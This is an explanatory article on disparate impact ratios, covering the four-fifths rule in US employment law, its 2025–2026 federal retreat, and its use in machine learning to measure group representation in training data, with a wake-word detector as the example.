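# Disparate impact ratios as a measure of group representation in training and validation data

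## Groups, datasets and the basic ratio

The disparate impact ratio compares how often something, such as being hired, happens to members of two groups. It is the rate for one group divided by the rate for the other. A ratio of 1 means the rates are equal, and 0.5 means the first group's rate is half the second's. US agencies wrote the ratio into their hiring guidelines in 1978, and machine-learning researchers later applied it to the data that computer models learn from. In a typical case, a company's collection of speech recordings has fewer recordings of women than of men, and an auditor has to express that imbalance as a number and explain what it means.

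In *OK Aura, Be Fair With Me*, López, Delgado-Santos and colleagues (2026) build a wake-up word detector, a small program that runs all the time on a device and switches on a voice assistant when somebody says "OK Aura". Their collection holds about 5,800 clips from 546 speakers, with all the speech in Spanish. In the part used to build the detector, 2,131 clips have a female speaker and 2,974 have a male one.

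A gap of 843 clips matters in a collection of five thousand but hardly at all in a collection of a million, so a share or a ratio is more informative. Women account for 41.74% of these clips. Dividing 2,131 by 2,974 gives a ratio of about 0.72, or 72 clips of women for every 100 of men. With only two groups, the share and the ratio carry the same information (a share of *p* corresponds to a ratio of *p*/(1 − *p*)). With more groups, the share also depends on the groups not being compared. In the OK Aura collection, which has fifteen accent labels, adding Mexican recordings lowers the share of northern Spanish speakers but does not change the ratio of northern to southern speakers.

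The ratio of 0.72 shows only that the dataset has 72 clips of women for every 100 of men. It does not show whether the detector misses women more often, or whether 0.72 is low given who will use the product. Both questions depend on what developers do with the clips.

### Training, validation and test data

Developers usually divide a dataset into three parts. The model learns from one of them, the *training data*. In the OK Aura work, the program took training clips in batches of 128, compared the model's answers with the correct ones, and adjusted the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. It went through all the training clips as many as 700 times.

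Developers use the *validation data* to check the model's performance during training and to make decisions about the training. The model is not trained on these clips. When performance on them stopped improving, López and colleagues made the adjustments to the model ten times smaller. They ended training after four such cuts in a row without improvement, and used the error on the validation clips to choose which saved version of the model to keep.

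That choice makes a third part necessary. The version that does best on the validation clips may have won partly by luck, so its validation score may overstate how well it performs. Developers make the final measurement on the *test data*, which they don't use for learning or choosing. The OK Aura test set has 575 clips from 47 speakers. The counts of 2,131 and 2,974 cover the training and validation data together and exclude the test clips.

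### Groups, labels and predictions

For an auditor, a *group* is a set of people who share a recorded characteristic. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces US federal law against discrimination at work, including in hiring, and its *Definitions* cover groups identifiable by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The OK Aura collection records sex (as female or male), age (in five bands) and accent.

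López and colleagues look at each of these attributes separately, which is the simplest approach but can hide gaps in representation. For example, a dataset of 50 young women and 50 older men has a perfect ratio of 1 for both sex and age, but contains no older women. The US agencies took the same approach in 1979. In the EEOC's *Questions & Answers*, guidance on how to apply the hiring guidelines, they told employers to compare men with women and racial groups with one another, but did not require them to compare, for example, Black women with white men. The EEOC's later guidance on hiring software, *Select Issues* (2023), covered combinations of attributes, with Asian women as its example.

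The ratio also requires knowing which group each record belongs to, and this information is often missing. Common Voice, a public collection of donated speech, lets contributors choose whether to give their age, sex or accent, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Expanding Gender Options on Common Voice*. The OK Aura developers used Common Voice and other public collections for extra training and validation material, but left them out of the fairness figures, in part because the demographic details were missing or too coarse. The 0.72 therefore describes only the clips with a known speaker, not all the data the detector learned from.

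Each clip also has a *label*, which is the correct answer for that clip. The label is positive if the clip contains the phrase "OK Aura" and negative if it does not. Some negatives are deliberately difficult, such as "Hola Laura". A *prediction* is the model's answer. The detector gives each 1.5-second stretch of audio a score between 0 and 1, and the developers set the threshold between "phrase absent" and "phrase present" at 0.5. The label and prediction disagree when the detector misses a real "OK Aura" or switches on when nobody said the phrase.

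An auditor can compute disparate impact ratios from clip counts and labels at the start of a project, before any model is trained. Measuring a performance gap, meaning a difference between groups in accuracy or error rate, requires predictions from a trained model.

### The selection rate and the ratio

The ratio comes from hiring, and it is easiest to follow there. A group's *selection rate* is the number of its members whom the employer selects, divided by the number who were candidates. The *selection-rate ratio* is one group's selection rate divided by that of the comparison group. Suppose 80 men and 40 women apply for a job:

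| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 80 | 48 | 48/80 = 0.60 |
| Women | 40 | 12 | 12/40 = 0.30 |

The ratio is 0.30/0.60 = 0.50. A woman who applied had half the chance of a man who applied.

These are the agencies' own figures from 1979, except that their example compares white and Black applicants. The EEOC used the figures again in 2023 for a personality test scored by an algorithm. Under the agencies' procedure, the employer calculates each group's selection rate, finds the highest, divides every other group's rate by it, and checks whether any group falls substantially short, which usually means a ratio below 0.8. Because the highest rate is always the denominator, the ratio cannot exceed 1. An analyst who always uses the men's rate as the denominator will sometimes get ratios above 1, and one who inverts the ratio in this example will report 2.0 for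 the same data. A ratio is therefore close to useless unless the report states which group's rate is the denominator.

The ratio depends on the number of candidates as well as the number selected. Under the EEOC guidance, an applicant is anyone who has indicated an interest in the job, and a person who withdraws voluntarily no longer counts. Suppose 10 of the 28 unsuccessful women had withdrawn before the employer decided. The women's rate becomes 12/30, or 0.40, and the ratio rises from 0.50 to 0.67, although the employer hired the same people.

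There is another feature of the ratio that matters a good deal once it leaves the hiring office. It takes the size of the groups out of the comparison. Among the 60 people hired there are 12 women and 48 men, a ratio of 0.25. That figure is the product of two others: there were half as many women as men among the applicants (40/80 = 0.50), and each woman had half the chance of getting through (0.50 again). In general,

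women hired / men hired = (women applying / men applying) × selection-rate ratio.

If the employer hires 24 of the 40 women, their selection rate is 0.60, the same as the men's, and the selection-rate ratio is 1. The employer still hires only half as many women as men, because only half as many applied. The selection-rate ratio does not measure how many people from each group applied. The auditor with the speech recordings wants to know how well each group is represented in them, which the ratio from employment law, taken strictly, does not show.

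### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law on job discrimination, which rests mainly on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* is intentional discrimination, such as a manager's refusal to hire women. *Disparate impact* arises when a practice that appears neutral disadvantages one group more than another. The EEOC's example is a physical agility test that screens out far more women than men. An employer can defend such a test by showing that the job requires it.

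The ratio is a measure of disparate impact because anyone can compute it without knowing the employer's intent. For the same reason, a low ratio does not establish intent. How far the law may rely on effects alone is now disputed. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they contemplate liability without regard to an employer's likely intent. The dispute concerns legal consequences and does not change how the ratio is calculated.

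The distinction applies fairly well to data. A team that advertises for volunteers on an engineering campus may end up with mostly male voices, even if it turns no women away and doesn't intend the imbalance.

### One division, several things to count

The same calculation works for audio clips instead of job applicants. With the same numbers, a dataset has 80 recordings of men, of which 48 contain "OK Aura", and 40 recordings of women, of which 12 do. The ratio is again 0.50, which now means that a woman's clip is half as likely as a man's to contain the phrase. Unlike a job offer, a positive label here only describes a recording, so having more of them does not in itself benefit women.

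The clips may still cause a different problem. DataEval's *Dataset Bias and Coverage*, the documentation of a software package for checking datasets, explains that a model can fit its training data by learning an incidental association between labels and some other feature of the records. A detector trained on these clips might rate the phrase as slightly less likely to be present when the voice is female. Collecting more recordings of women in the same proportions, 12 positives in every 40, would not remove that association.

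The same made-up dataset has 40 clips of women and 80 of men, which also gives a ratio of 0.50. The concern here is that the model has few examples of women's voices to learn from, and more recordings would help even in the same proportions. An auditor who reports "a ratio of 0.50" for this dataset could therefore mean either ratio, and the two call for different remedies. This ambiguity arises in practice because writers on fairness use "disparate impact" for more than one such quantity.

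Another ratio compares how often the detector predicts the phrase in each group. Suppose it detects the phrase in 48 of the men's clips and 12 of the women's. The ratio of the two detection rates is 0.50. A flawless detector would produce the same ratio, given the labels, but so would one that picked the wrong 12 women's clips and missed every woman who said "OK Aura". Comparing detection rates therefore does not measure how many detections are correct.

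The ratio depends on whether we count clips or speakers. The OK Aura test set has 254 clips of women and 321 of men, a ratio of 0.79. The clips come from 20 women and 27 men, a ratio of 0.74. Both figures are correct, but one volunteer can contribute a hundred clips, so a clip count doesn't measure how many different voices a dataset contains.

The ratio can be compared with 1, which means equal numbers of each group, or with the ratio expected where the model will be used. DataEval measures how evenly the records spread over the values of a factor, and treats as a separate property whether the data match the conditions of use. Google's *Fairness*, an introductory lesson on building models, describes skew as over- or under-representation relative to real-world prevalence. If half the users of a voice assistant are women, the OK Aura data, with 72 clips of women per 100 of men, contain too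 few women by either standard. If 30% of the users are women, the matching figure is about 43 per 100, so the same data contain too few women for equal numbers but more than enough to match the users. A developer might still want equal numbers, for instance to make sure that the detector works well for the women who do use it. Employment law makes a similar distinction. Under the EEOC (2024) rules, selection rates are the test for selection procedures, while a group's presence in a job, compared with its presence in the labor market, is a separate matter that can count against an employer who kept no records of impact.

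None of these ratios shows whether the detector will work less well for women. The group with fewer recordings, which in speech recognition is usually women, does not always get the worse model. In *Twists, Humps, and Pebbles*, Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2024) tested two multilingual speech recognition models on three datasets covering 19 languages. They found systematic gaps between men and women, but which sex the models recognized better varied with the dataset and the language. They tested finished models, so their result leaves open how much an imbalance in the training data contributes. An auditor who wants to know which sex the OK Aura detector serves worse therefore has to run it on test clips from both and count the errors.

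## The four-fifths rule in US employment law

The 0.8 threshold grew out of a dispute about written tests for job applicants. In the early 1960s, many employers used these tests, which often shut out minority applicants without any evidence that higher scorers did better work. According to *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), issued by the EEOC and three other federal agencies, Congress sought a balance in the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Title VII of the act bans discrimination in hiring but lets an employer use a "professionally developed ability test", provided the employer does not design, intend or use it to discriminate.

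Some employers read Title VII as allowing any test written by a professional, provided they did not mean to exclude anyone. The EEOC rejected that reading in its first testing guidelines in 1966, and the Labor Department did the same for federal contractors in 1968. In the government's view, a test that screened out a higher proportion of minority applicants was unlawful, whatever the employer intended, unless the employer could show that the test measured or predicted job performance. The Office of Legal Counsel treats this view as the original mistake in its 2026 opinion against the agencies' doctrine. It argues that the EEOC went beyond the words of Title VII, which forbids discrimination "because of" race or sex.

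### Griggs v. Duke Power

The Supreme Court sided with the government in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power, a North Carolina utility, had segregated its jobs by race. It already required a high school diploma for its better jobs, and on the day Title VII took effect, it began requiring written tests as well. The lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The justices held unanimously that good intentions were not enough, because Congress was concerned with the effects of employment practices as well as the motives behind them. Neither the diploma nor the tests were significantly related to job performance.

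The Court relied on statistics from outside the company. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In a separate EEOC case, 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates had passed a set of tests that included Duke Power's. Dividing the Black rate by the white rate gives selection-rate ratios of 0.35 and 0.10. These differences were so large that the Court did not have to decide how low a ratio must be to show disparate impact, and it set no threshold.

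### Why 80 percent

Specialists usually credit California with the first official use of the 80% test, in guidelines the state published in October 1972. The guidelines came out of the work of the Technical Advisory Committee on Testing, a panel of 32 specialists that the state's Fair Employment Practice Commission set up in 1971.

Personnel psychologists often explain the 80% figure as a compromise between committee members who wanted 70% and others who wanted 90%. This account is a recollection from long after the event, so it may be unreliable. When the federal agencies adopted the figure in 1978, they explained why they wanted a rule of thumb but not why they chose 80%. There is no sign that anyone derived it from data on employers, so it is safest to treat 0.8 as a convention.

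The federal version took longer. By the end of 1976 the EEOC had one set of testing guidelines, and the Justice Department, Labor Department and Civil Service Commission had another. The Carter administration pushed for a single position. The agencies published a draft in December 1977, received comments from more than 200 organizations and individuals, heard a day of testimony in April 1978, and published the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures that August.

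Some employers and professionals criticized the rule in their comments and wanted a test of statistical significance, which checks whether chance alone could plausibly have produced the difference between two groups. Some civil rights groups objected that the rule would allow some unlawful discrimination. The EEOC and its partner agencies told the employers that most of them hire too few people for a significance test to be the main tool, and that courts had found adverse impact without one. In the EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979), the agencies added that such a test will probably miss even a large real difference when the sample is small.

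The agencies answered the civil rights groups that the rule does not define discrimination. It only gives officials a basis for a first inference and for asking the employer for more information, and a complainant can prove unlawful discrimination at any ratio. That is correct, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because an employer with a ratio of 0.85 could usually expect not to hear from the agencies, which was what worried the groups.

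### Section 4(D), step by step

The rule is in section 4(D) of the guidelines. Employers first apply it to the whole selection process for one job, so the application form, written test, interview and background check all count together. They may do the calculation once a year and may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the relevant labor force.

It then divides each group's selection rate by the highest one, as the EEOC does in this example with four groups:

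| Group | Selection rate | Ratio to the highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 1.00 |
| Black | 51% | 0.85 |
| Hispanic | 48% | 0.80 |
| American Indian | 45% | 0.75 |

Only the American Indian rate indicates adverse impact. The Hispanic rate is exactly at the four-fifths threshold. The text of section 4(D) covers only ratios below or above that threshold, but this example established that a ratio of exactly 0.80 passes.

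Because the group with the highest rate sets the standard, whichever group that is, the rule can also work in favor of men or white applicants. The Office of Legal Counsel makes a similar point about the law as a whole, citing the Supreme Court's statement in Griggs that Title VII protects members of "minority or majority" groups.

An employer whose ratio is 0.75 has not necessarily broken the law. It has reached the point where the agencies expect it either to change the procedure or to *validate* it, which means showing that the procedure has a real connection with the job. The guidelines accept three kinds of proof:

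- *Criterion-related validity* is a statistical relationship between scores and later performance. For example, people who score higher on a test also do better work.
- *Content validity* means that the test samples the job itself. The agencies' example is a typing test for a typist.
- *Construct validity* means that the test measures an underlying trait that the job requires, such as leadership ability.

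An employer whose ratio is above 0.8 usually doesn't have to validate its selection procedures, so the rule mainly serves to decide which employers do. The agencies called it a practical device for keeping their attention on "serious discrepancies". Because they had limited staff, they preferred to focus on employers whose practices excluded people.

The four-fifths rule gives employers a reason to watch the ratio rather than the quality of their tests. Psychologists told the agencies in 1978 that the draft guidelines encouraged employers to use invalid procedures as long as the numbers were acceptable. The agencies changed the wording but kept the principle that employers can remove the adverse impact instead of validating the procedure. Validation is also expensive. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 documentation items that the guidelines treat as essential for a criterion-related study,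 19 for content validity and 25 for construct validity. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, observe that employers therefore had strong incentives to avoid triggering scrutiny.

Measuring the whole process first allows one step to make up for another. An employer might keep a written test that many Black applicants fail, then hire enough of those who pass to bring the overall ratio above 0.8. The agencies said they would normally take no action against such an employer, a policy they called the "bottom line". Employee representatives objected that the right to fair treatment belongs to individuals, and that hiring some minority applicants does not justify shutting out others. The agencies left this question of law to the courts.

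In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that favorable final promotion figures were no defense against a claim by Black candidates who had failed a written test. About 54% of Black candidates had passed the test, against 80% of white candidates, which is a ratio of 0.68. Connecticut then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones. A ratio calculated only for the whole process would have missed the disparity in the test.

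### When a low ratio is excusable, and a high one is not

The EEOC built exceptions into section 4(D) in both directions, including one for small numbers. If an employer selects three of 20 male applicants and one of 10 female applicants, the rates are 15% and 10%, and the ratio is 0.67. The agencies would not ask this employer to validate its selection procedure without more evidence, because one different decision could change the result. In another of the EEOC's examples, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant in place of a white one, the Black rate would have been higher than the white rate. Investigators can instead look at a longer period or at the results of the same procedure elsewhere, and a gap that persists year after year does count.

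A ratio above 0.8 is no guarantee of safety either. Smaller differences can amount to adverse impact if they are "significant in both statistical and practical terms". The agencies illustrated this with arrest records. They assumed, for the sake of argument, that a ban on applicants with an arrest record would disqualify 10% of Hispanic people nationwide and 4% of white people who are not Hispanic. The selection rates are then 90% and 96%, and the ratio is 0.94. But the ban disqualifies Hispanic people at two and a half times the white rate, and national figures rest on enough people to rule out chance. The agencies would treat that as adverse impact. (How far a ratio depends on counting successes or failures, and on the size of the sample, is a numerical problem of its own.)

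Recruitment can also distort the ratio by changing the number of applicants. If an employer hires 30 of 100 men and 15 of 50 women, the ratio is 1. Suppose the employer advertises widely to women the following year and 100 apply, but many of the additional applicants lack the training, and it hires 20 women. The women's selection rate falls from 30% to 20% and the ratio from 1 to 0.67, although the employer hires more women than before. Section 4(D) allows for this where special recruiting has made the applicants from one group unlike the normal pool.

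The four-fifths rule can also miss discrimination that discourages people from applying. If an employer has a reputation for turning women away, perhaps only 20 will apply. If it hires six of them and 30% of the men who apply, its ratio is 1. The agencies saw that a mechanical rule "would allow an employer to evade scrutiny because of its own discrimination", so section 4(D) also lets them find adverse impact at a ratio above four-fifths when the employer's actions have discouraged a group from applying.

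### What a court asks

Judges don't have to follow the guidelines, which describe how the agencies will use their own discretion. Most of the law on disparate impact has come from private lawsuits and cases brought by civil rights groups. Since the Civil Rights Act of 1991, a Title VII case that reaches trial has gone through three steps. The physical agility test from the EEOC's definition of disparate impact illustrates these steps.

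1. The women who failed the test must show that this particular practice causes a disparate impact. Lawyers call this the *prima facie* case, meaning enough evidence to require an answer.
2. The employer must then show that the test is job-related and "consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the women can still win by pointing to an alternative that would serve the employer equally well with less impact, and that the employer refuses to adopt.

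Congress wrote the second step partly to overrule the Supreme Court. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Court had held that an employer need only produce some evidence of a business justification, and that the workers had to persuade the judge the justification was wrong. The 1991 Act put the burden of proof on the employer but kept the decision's requirement that workers identify the specific practice that caused the disparity.

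The four-fifths rule can matter only at the first step, and even there courts have not adopted it as the test. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), a case about promotions based on supervisors' personal judgment, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote for four members of the Court that critics had attacked the rule on technical grounds and that it had not provided "more than a rule of thumb for the courts". Federal appeals courts have since said much the same. Raghavan and Kim explain that these courts usually want evidence that chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference in selection rates. Some also ask whether the difference is large enough to matter in practice, which a judge may assess using the four-fifths ratio, among other measures.

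In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), the four-fifths rule and a test of statistical significance gave different results. Black police officers challenged their department's drug test of hair samples. Over eight years, about 1.3% of Black officers and cadets had tested positive for cocaine, against just under 0.3% of white ones. Because nearly everyone passed, the ratio of the pass rates was about 0.99, well above the four-fifths threshold. The appeals court nevertheless held that the officers had made their prima facie case, because the difference was statistically significant. It said that courts "should not treat the rule as generally decisive". The city could still defend the test at the second step.

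Courts have accepted ratios below 0.8 as enough for a prima facie case, but have sometimes declined to, particularly when few people took the test. Raghavan and Kim write that such a ratio is "neither necessary nor sufficient" to prove disparate impact. The 0.8 threshold is therefore a guide for enforcement agencies on when to ask for more evidence, not the legal limit for discrimination.

### Comparing a workforce or a jury with a population

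A selection rate can't be calculated without a list of candidates, but US courts also consider statistics that compare a workforce or jury with the population it was drawn from. The leading jury case is *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977). People with Mexican American surnames or origins made up 79% of the population of Hidalgo County, Texas, but only 339 of the 870 people (39%) whom the county summoned for grand jury service over 11 years. If the county had drawn names at random, about 688 would have been Mexican American. The Supreme Court treated the gap as evidence of discrimination that the state had to rebut, which it failed to do.

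The comparison depends heavily on the choice of population, which was the central issue in *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977). Hazelwood, in the suburbs of St. Louis, had hired 405 teachers over two school years after Title VII began to cover it, and 15 of them were Black. The government compared this with the teachers of the whole St. Louis area, 15.4% of whom were Black, which would imply about 62 Black teachers among the 405. The district wanted to exclude the city of St. Louis, whose own schools had made special efforts to hire Black teachers. Without the city, the figure fell to 5.7%, or about 23 teachers. Chance could explain the resulting shortfall of 8, but not the shortfall of 47 under the government's comparison. The Supreme Court sent the case back for the lower courts to determine the right labor market.

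Both cases were about intentional discrimination. Lawyers used the make-up of the jury lists and the teaching staff to argue that someone had been choosing by race, which plaintiffs in a disparate impact case don't have to prove. Composition figures are weaker evidence that a neutral practice caused harm, because they do not identify the practice. In Wards Cove, the plaintiffs showed that an Alaskan salmon cannery had mostly nonwhite workers on its cannery lines and mostly white workers in its other jobs. The Supreme Court held that this imbalance was not enough by itself to make their case. A group may be underrepresented in a job because its members failed a test, because they never applied, or because few had the qualifications. Title VII also states that employers need not give any group preferential treatment because of an imbalance between their workforce and the available labor force.

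Population figures can still be used in a disparate impact case as a substitute for data on applicants. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), Alabama required its prison guards to be at least five feet two inches tall and to weigh at least 120 pounds. The Court relied on national statistics showing that the two requirements together would exclude about 41% of women and less than 1% of men. Data on actual applicants would have been misleading, since women who knew they were too short had no reason to apply. Treating the adult population as the candidates gives selection rates of about 59% for women and over 99% for men, a ratio of about 0.6.

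The OK Aura collection's ratio of 72 clips of women for every 100 of men is composition evidence. Auditors have no record of people who applied to be in the dataset and were rejected. The agencies wrote section 4(D) for selection rates, so there is no legal reason to treat 0.72 as falling short of 0.8. Hazelwood is a closer parallel, and the dispute in that case was over which population to use for comparison.

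### The federal retreat since 2025

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules. Its stated aim, quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), was to eliminate disparate impact liability in all contexts "to the maximum degree possible". In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers federally funded programs. The EEOC decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact. Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal, its only remaining Democrat, objected that employers increasingly make decisions with AI tools that can contain "inherent biases", according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*.

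In February 2026 the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department whether the agency's reading of Title VII was constitutional. The department's Office of Legal Counsel answered in June that it was not. The office reasoned that the Constitution forbids the government to discriminate intentionally by race but does not guarantee equal outcomes. It argued that the fear of a disparate impact suit gives employers a reason to make decisions by race to avoid statistical disparities, and that the government may not push employers into doing what it could not do itself.

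*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) arose from a promotion exam that the city of New Haven gave its firefighters, on which white candidates outperformed the others. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact suit, and the firefighters who would have been promoted sued. The Supreme Court ruled in their favor, holding that the city could not discard the results without a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise lose a disparate impact case.

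The office reads Ricci as a reason to worry about the doctrine, but the case can also be read as a sign that Title VII already stops employers from overreacting to it. The office replies that New Haven felt the pressure even though it faced no real liability. The Supreme Court left the constitutional question undecided in Ricci and has not resolved it since. In a separate opinion in that case, Justice Antonin Scalia raised the idea that disparate impact might survive as a tool to "smoke out" intentional discrimination. In 2015 the Court extended disparate impact to housing law, but warned that liability based on statistics alone would raise serious constitutional problems.

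The Office of Legal Counsel wants to keep the doctrine only in Scalia's form. It would presume that requirements such as aptitude tests, background checks and diplomas are job-related, and an employer would need only a rational business purpose. Workers would always have to prove both that the specific practice caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative with less impact exists. That would be a large change from the 1991 Act, under which workers win at the second of the three steps above if the employer cannot justify its practice, and need to prove an alternative only if it can. A presumption in favor of diplomas and aptitude tests is also hard to reconcile with Griggs, where the Court struck down those two requirements. The office answers that Duke Power's history of segregation made intentional discrimination a serious possibility, whatever the lower courts had found.

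The office devotes several pages to the burden of validation but does not discuss the four-fifths rule. The omission is odd because the office also complains that virtually every employment practice has some adverse impact on some group, so the guidelines bring race into nearly every decision. The rule exists partly to address this problem by letting employers ignore most small differences, but an employer still has to count its applicants by race to find out whether its ratio is above 0.8.

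The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which took over much of the Civil Service Commission's work, removed the Uniform Guidelines from its rules on federal hiring, effective July 31, 2026. Federal agencies must still use job-related and professionally developed procedures. OPM issued the change as an interim final rule, which takes effect at once, but OPM can revise or withdraw it after 60 days of public comment. The change has little direct effect on private employers.

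The EEOC's plans matter more for them. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the agency intends to rescind the interpretive part of the guidelines, which deals with adverse impact and validation, through a final rule that it projected for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. The duty to keep records by race, sex and ethnicity is on a slower track and has to go through public comment first. The agency is probably handling the two parts separately because its powers are limited. Under Title VII, it can make binding regulations only on procedure, records and reporting, according to the EEOC's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities*.

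The EEOC later sent the rescission of the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. No report of a final rule had appeared by early December 2026, so the EEOC's version of section 4(D) was apparently still in place. The agency had already rescinded related guidelines in July, the 1979 ones on voluntary affirmative action. *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (Colvin, 2026) reported that in October it also voted to drop its 2012 advice on applicants' criminal records. In 1979, the agencies had used arrest records as an example of a practice that could do harm even at a ratio well above 0.8.

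On July 21, 2026, the EEOC's commissioners also voted two to one to propose ending the annual reports that are the agency's main source of evidence on workforce composition. Since 1966, employers with at least 100 workers have had to report how many men, women and members of each racial and ethnic group they employ in broad job categories. The EEOC has used the data to set its priorities and to inform some investigations. The agency had estimated that the reports take employers about 5.2 million hours a year and cost them about $273 million, and it argued that it did not need them to enforce the law. Lucas added that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate in order to diversify. *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026) reported that former Democratic commissioners and civil rights organizations said the agency would lose a critical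 tool for uncovering patterns of discrimination.

Congress wrote the disparate impact provision into Title VII in 1991, and neither an agency nor a president can repeal it. The Justice Department's opinion does not bind the courts, and workers and state regulators can still sue. Rescinding the guidelines would not end an employer's liability, but it would remove the official method of defending a test. The National Law Review calls this the loss of a safe harbor and advises employers to keep their validation records. Courts may still treat the guidelines' validation standards as good practice, since they draw on decades of psychological research and case law, but nobody knows yet. The EEOC notes that its rescission would not change how other agencies apply the guidelines. Some states and cities are moving the other way. New York City, for example, requires employers who use automated hiring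 tools to publish an "impact ratio".

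## How machine learning took over the legal ratio

The four-fifths rule reached machine learning because employers and lenders had begun to let software make decisions about people, and outsiders who suspected discrimination often could not inspect the program. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, proposed examining the data instead. They presented the work at a data-mining conference in 2015, and their formula became the usual meaning of "disparate impact" in computer science. Earlier computer scientists had studied the rule, but as one of many measures of discrimination.

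### From a rule of thumb to a definition

The definition applies to a table of records. Each record has a protected attribute *X*, such as sex, a set of other attributes *Y*, such as education and test scores, and a yes-or-no outcome *C*, such as "will hire". *X* is 1 for the majority group and 0 for the minority. The dataset has disparate impact if

P(*C* = yes | *X* = 0) / P(*C* = yes | *X* = 1) ≤ 0.8.

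The numerator is the share of the minority group's records with the outcome "yes", and the denominator is the same share for the majority.

The definition is stricter than section 4(D) in one respect, since a ratio of exactly 0.80 passes under the guidelines but fails here. It is also simpler because, as Feldman and colleagues note, it doesn't account for statistical significance or any population outside the dataset.

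The same formula applies both to the outcomes already in the data and to the predictions of a *classifier*, a model that sorts records into categories. It gives a label-rate ratio when applied to recorded outcomes, which can differ a good deal from the ratio for a particular model's predictions.

### Predicting the protected attribute

To explain their test, Feldman and colleagues imagine an employer, Alice, who hires with a program that she says ignores sex. Bob has to check for disparate impact with her data but not her program. Deleting the column for sex doesn't rule out disparate impact, because other columns may reveal a person's sex. So Bob tries to predict each person's sex from the remaining columns. If he can't, Alice's program should not be able to treat men and women very differently, since it uses the same information.

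Bob measures his success by the *balanced error rate*, which is the average of the share of men he mistakes for women and the share of women he mistakes for men. Ordinary accuracy could overstate his success. In a dataset of 90 men and 10 women, he could guess "man" every time and be right 90% of the time, but his balanced error rate would be 0.5, the same as for a coin toss.

The central theorem is that a dataset admits disparate impact if and only if it is (1/2 − β/8)-predictable, where β is the share of the minority group that gets the positive outcome. A dataset admits disparate impact if some way of making decisions from *Y* has a ratio of 0.8 or less. It is predictable at a given level if some rule guesses *X* from *Y* with a balanced error rate no higher than that level.

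The proof uses a program's decision about a person to guess that person's sex. Suppose Alice's program selects 60% of men and 48% of women, a ratio of exactly 0.8. Bob guesses that everyone it selects is a man and everyone it rejects is a woman. He is wrong about 48% of the women and 40% of the men, so his balanced error rate is 0.44, which matches the formula (1/2 − 0.48/8). A more unequal program makes his guesses more accurate. With selection rates of 60% and 30%, his error rate falls to 0.35, well below the formula's threshold of 0.4625.

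The argument also works in reverse. If Bob has a good rule for guessing sex, an employer could select exactly the people it classifies as men, which would produce a low ratio. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) later extended the theorem to thresholds other than 0.8.

To certify a dataset, Bob trains a classifier to predict sex with the lowest balanced error rate he can get. If that rate is above 1/2 − β/8, he declares the dataset free of disparate impact. Feldman and colleagues tried this on three datasets, including the firefighters' exam results from *Ricci v. DeStefano*. The method wrongly certified only a few cases, all very close to the threshold.

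The certificate is weak when β is small, because the threshold is then close to 1/2 and a rule barely better than a coin toss can reach it. Feldman and colleagues point out that a company could exploit this by interviewing many minority applicants it doesn't intend to hire. The guarantee can also fail because Bob takes β from past outcomes, and a new program may be more selective. Suppose 2% of the men in a dataset and 1% of the women have a pilot's license, and nothing else in the data is related to sex. Bob's best balanced error rate is 0.495. If 30% of the women had the positive outcome in the past, his threshold is 0.4625, so he certifies the data. An employer who then hires only license holders has a ratio of 0.50.

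If a dataset fails the test, Feldman and colleagues propose repairing it by changing *Y* so that both groups have the same distribution of values and everyone keeps their rank within their own group. In their invented example, a man with a test score of 500 and a woman with 750 have the same rank within their own sex, so both receive 625. A full repair lowered a balanced measure of accuracy from about 74% to 72% on an income dataset, and from about 72% to 50%, which is no better than chance, on a German credit dataset. Some of the lost accuracy may not be worth keeping, since the original labels may reflect discrimination. But the repair also changes people's scores according to their sex or race, and under Ricci a remedy for disparate impact can itself be disparate treatment.

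### The p% rule

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, applied the ratio to predictions and built it into the training of the model. Their *p% rule* requires that

min(*a*/*b*, *b*/*a*) ≥ *p*/100,

where *a* and *b* are the two groups' rates of positive predictions. Taking the smaller of the two ratios means that it doesn't matter which group comes first. The 80% rule is the case where *p* is 80, and a *p* of 100 requires equal rates.

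One of their test datasets, a standard one in this research, covers 45,222 people and gives a positive label to anyone earning more than $50,000 a year. About 31% of the men and 11% of the women have that label, a ratio of 0.36. A model that reproduced these labels perfectly would fail the 80% rule by a wide margin.

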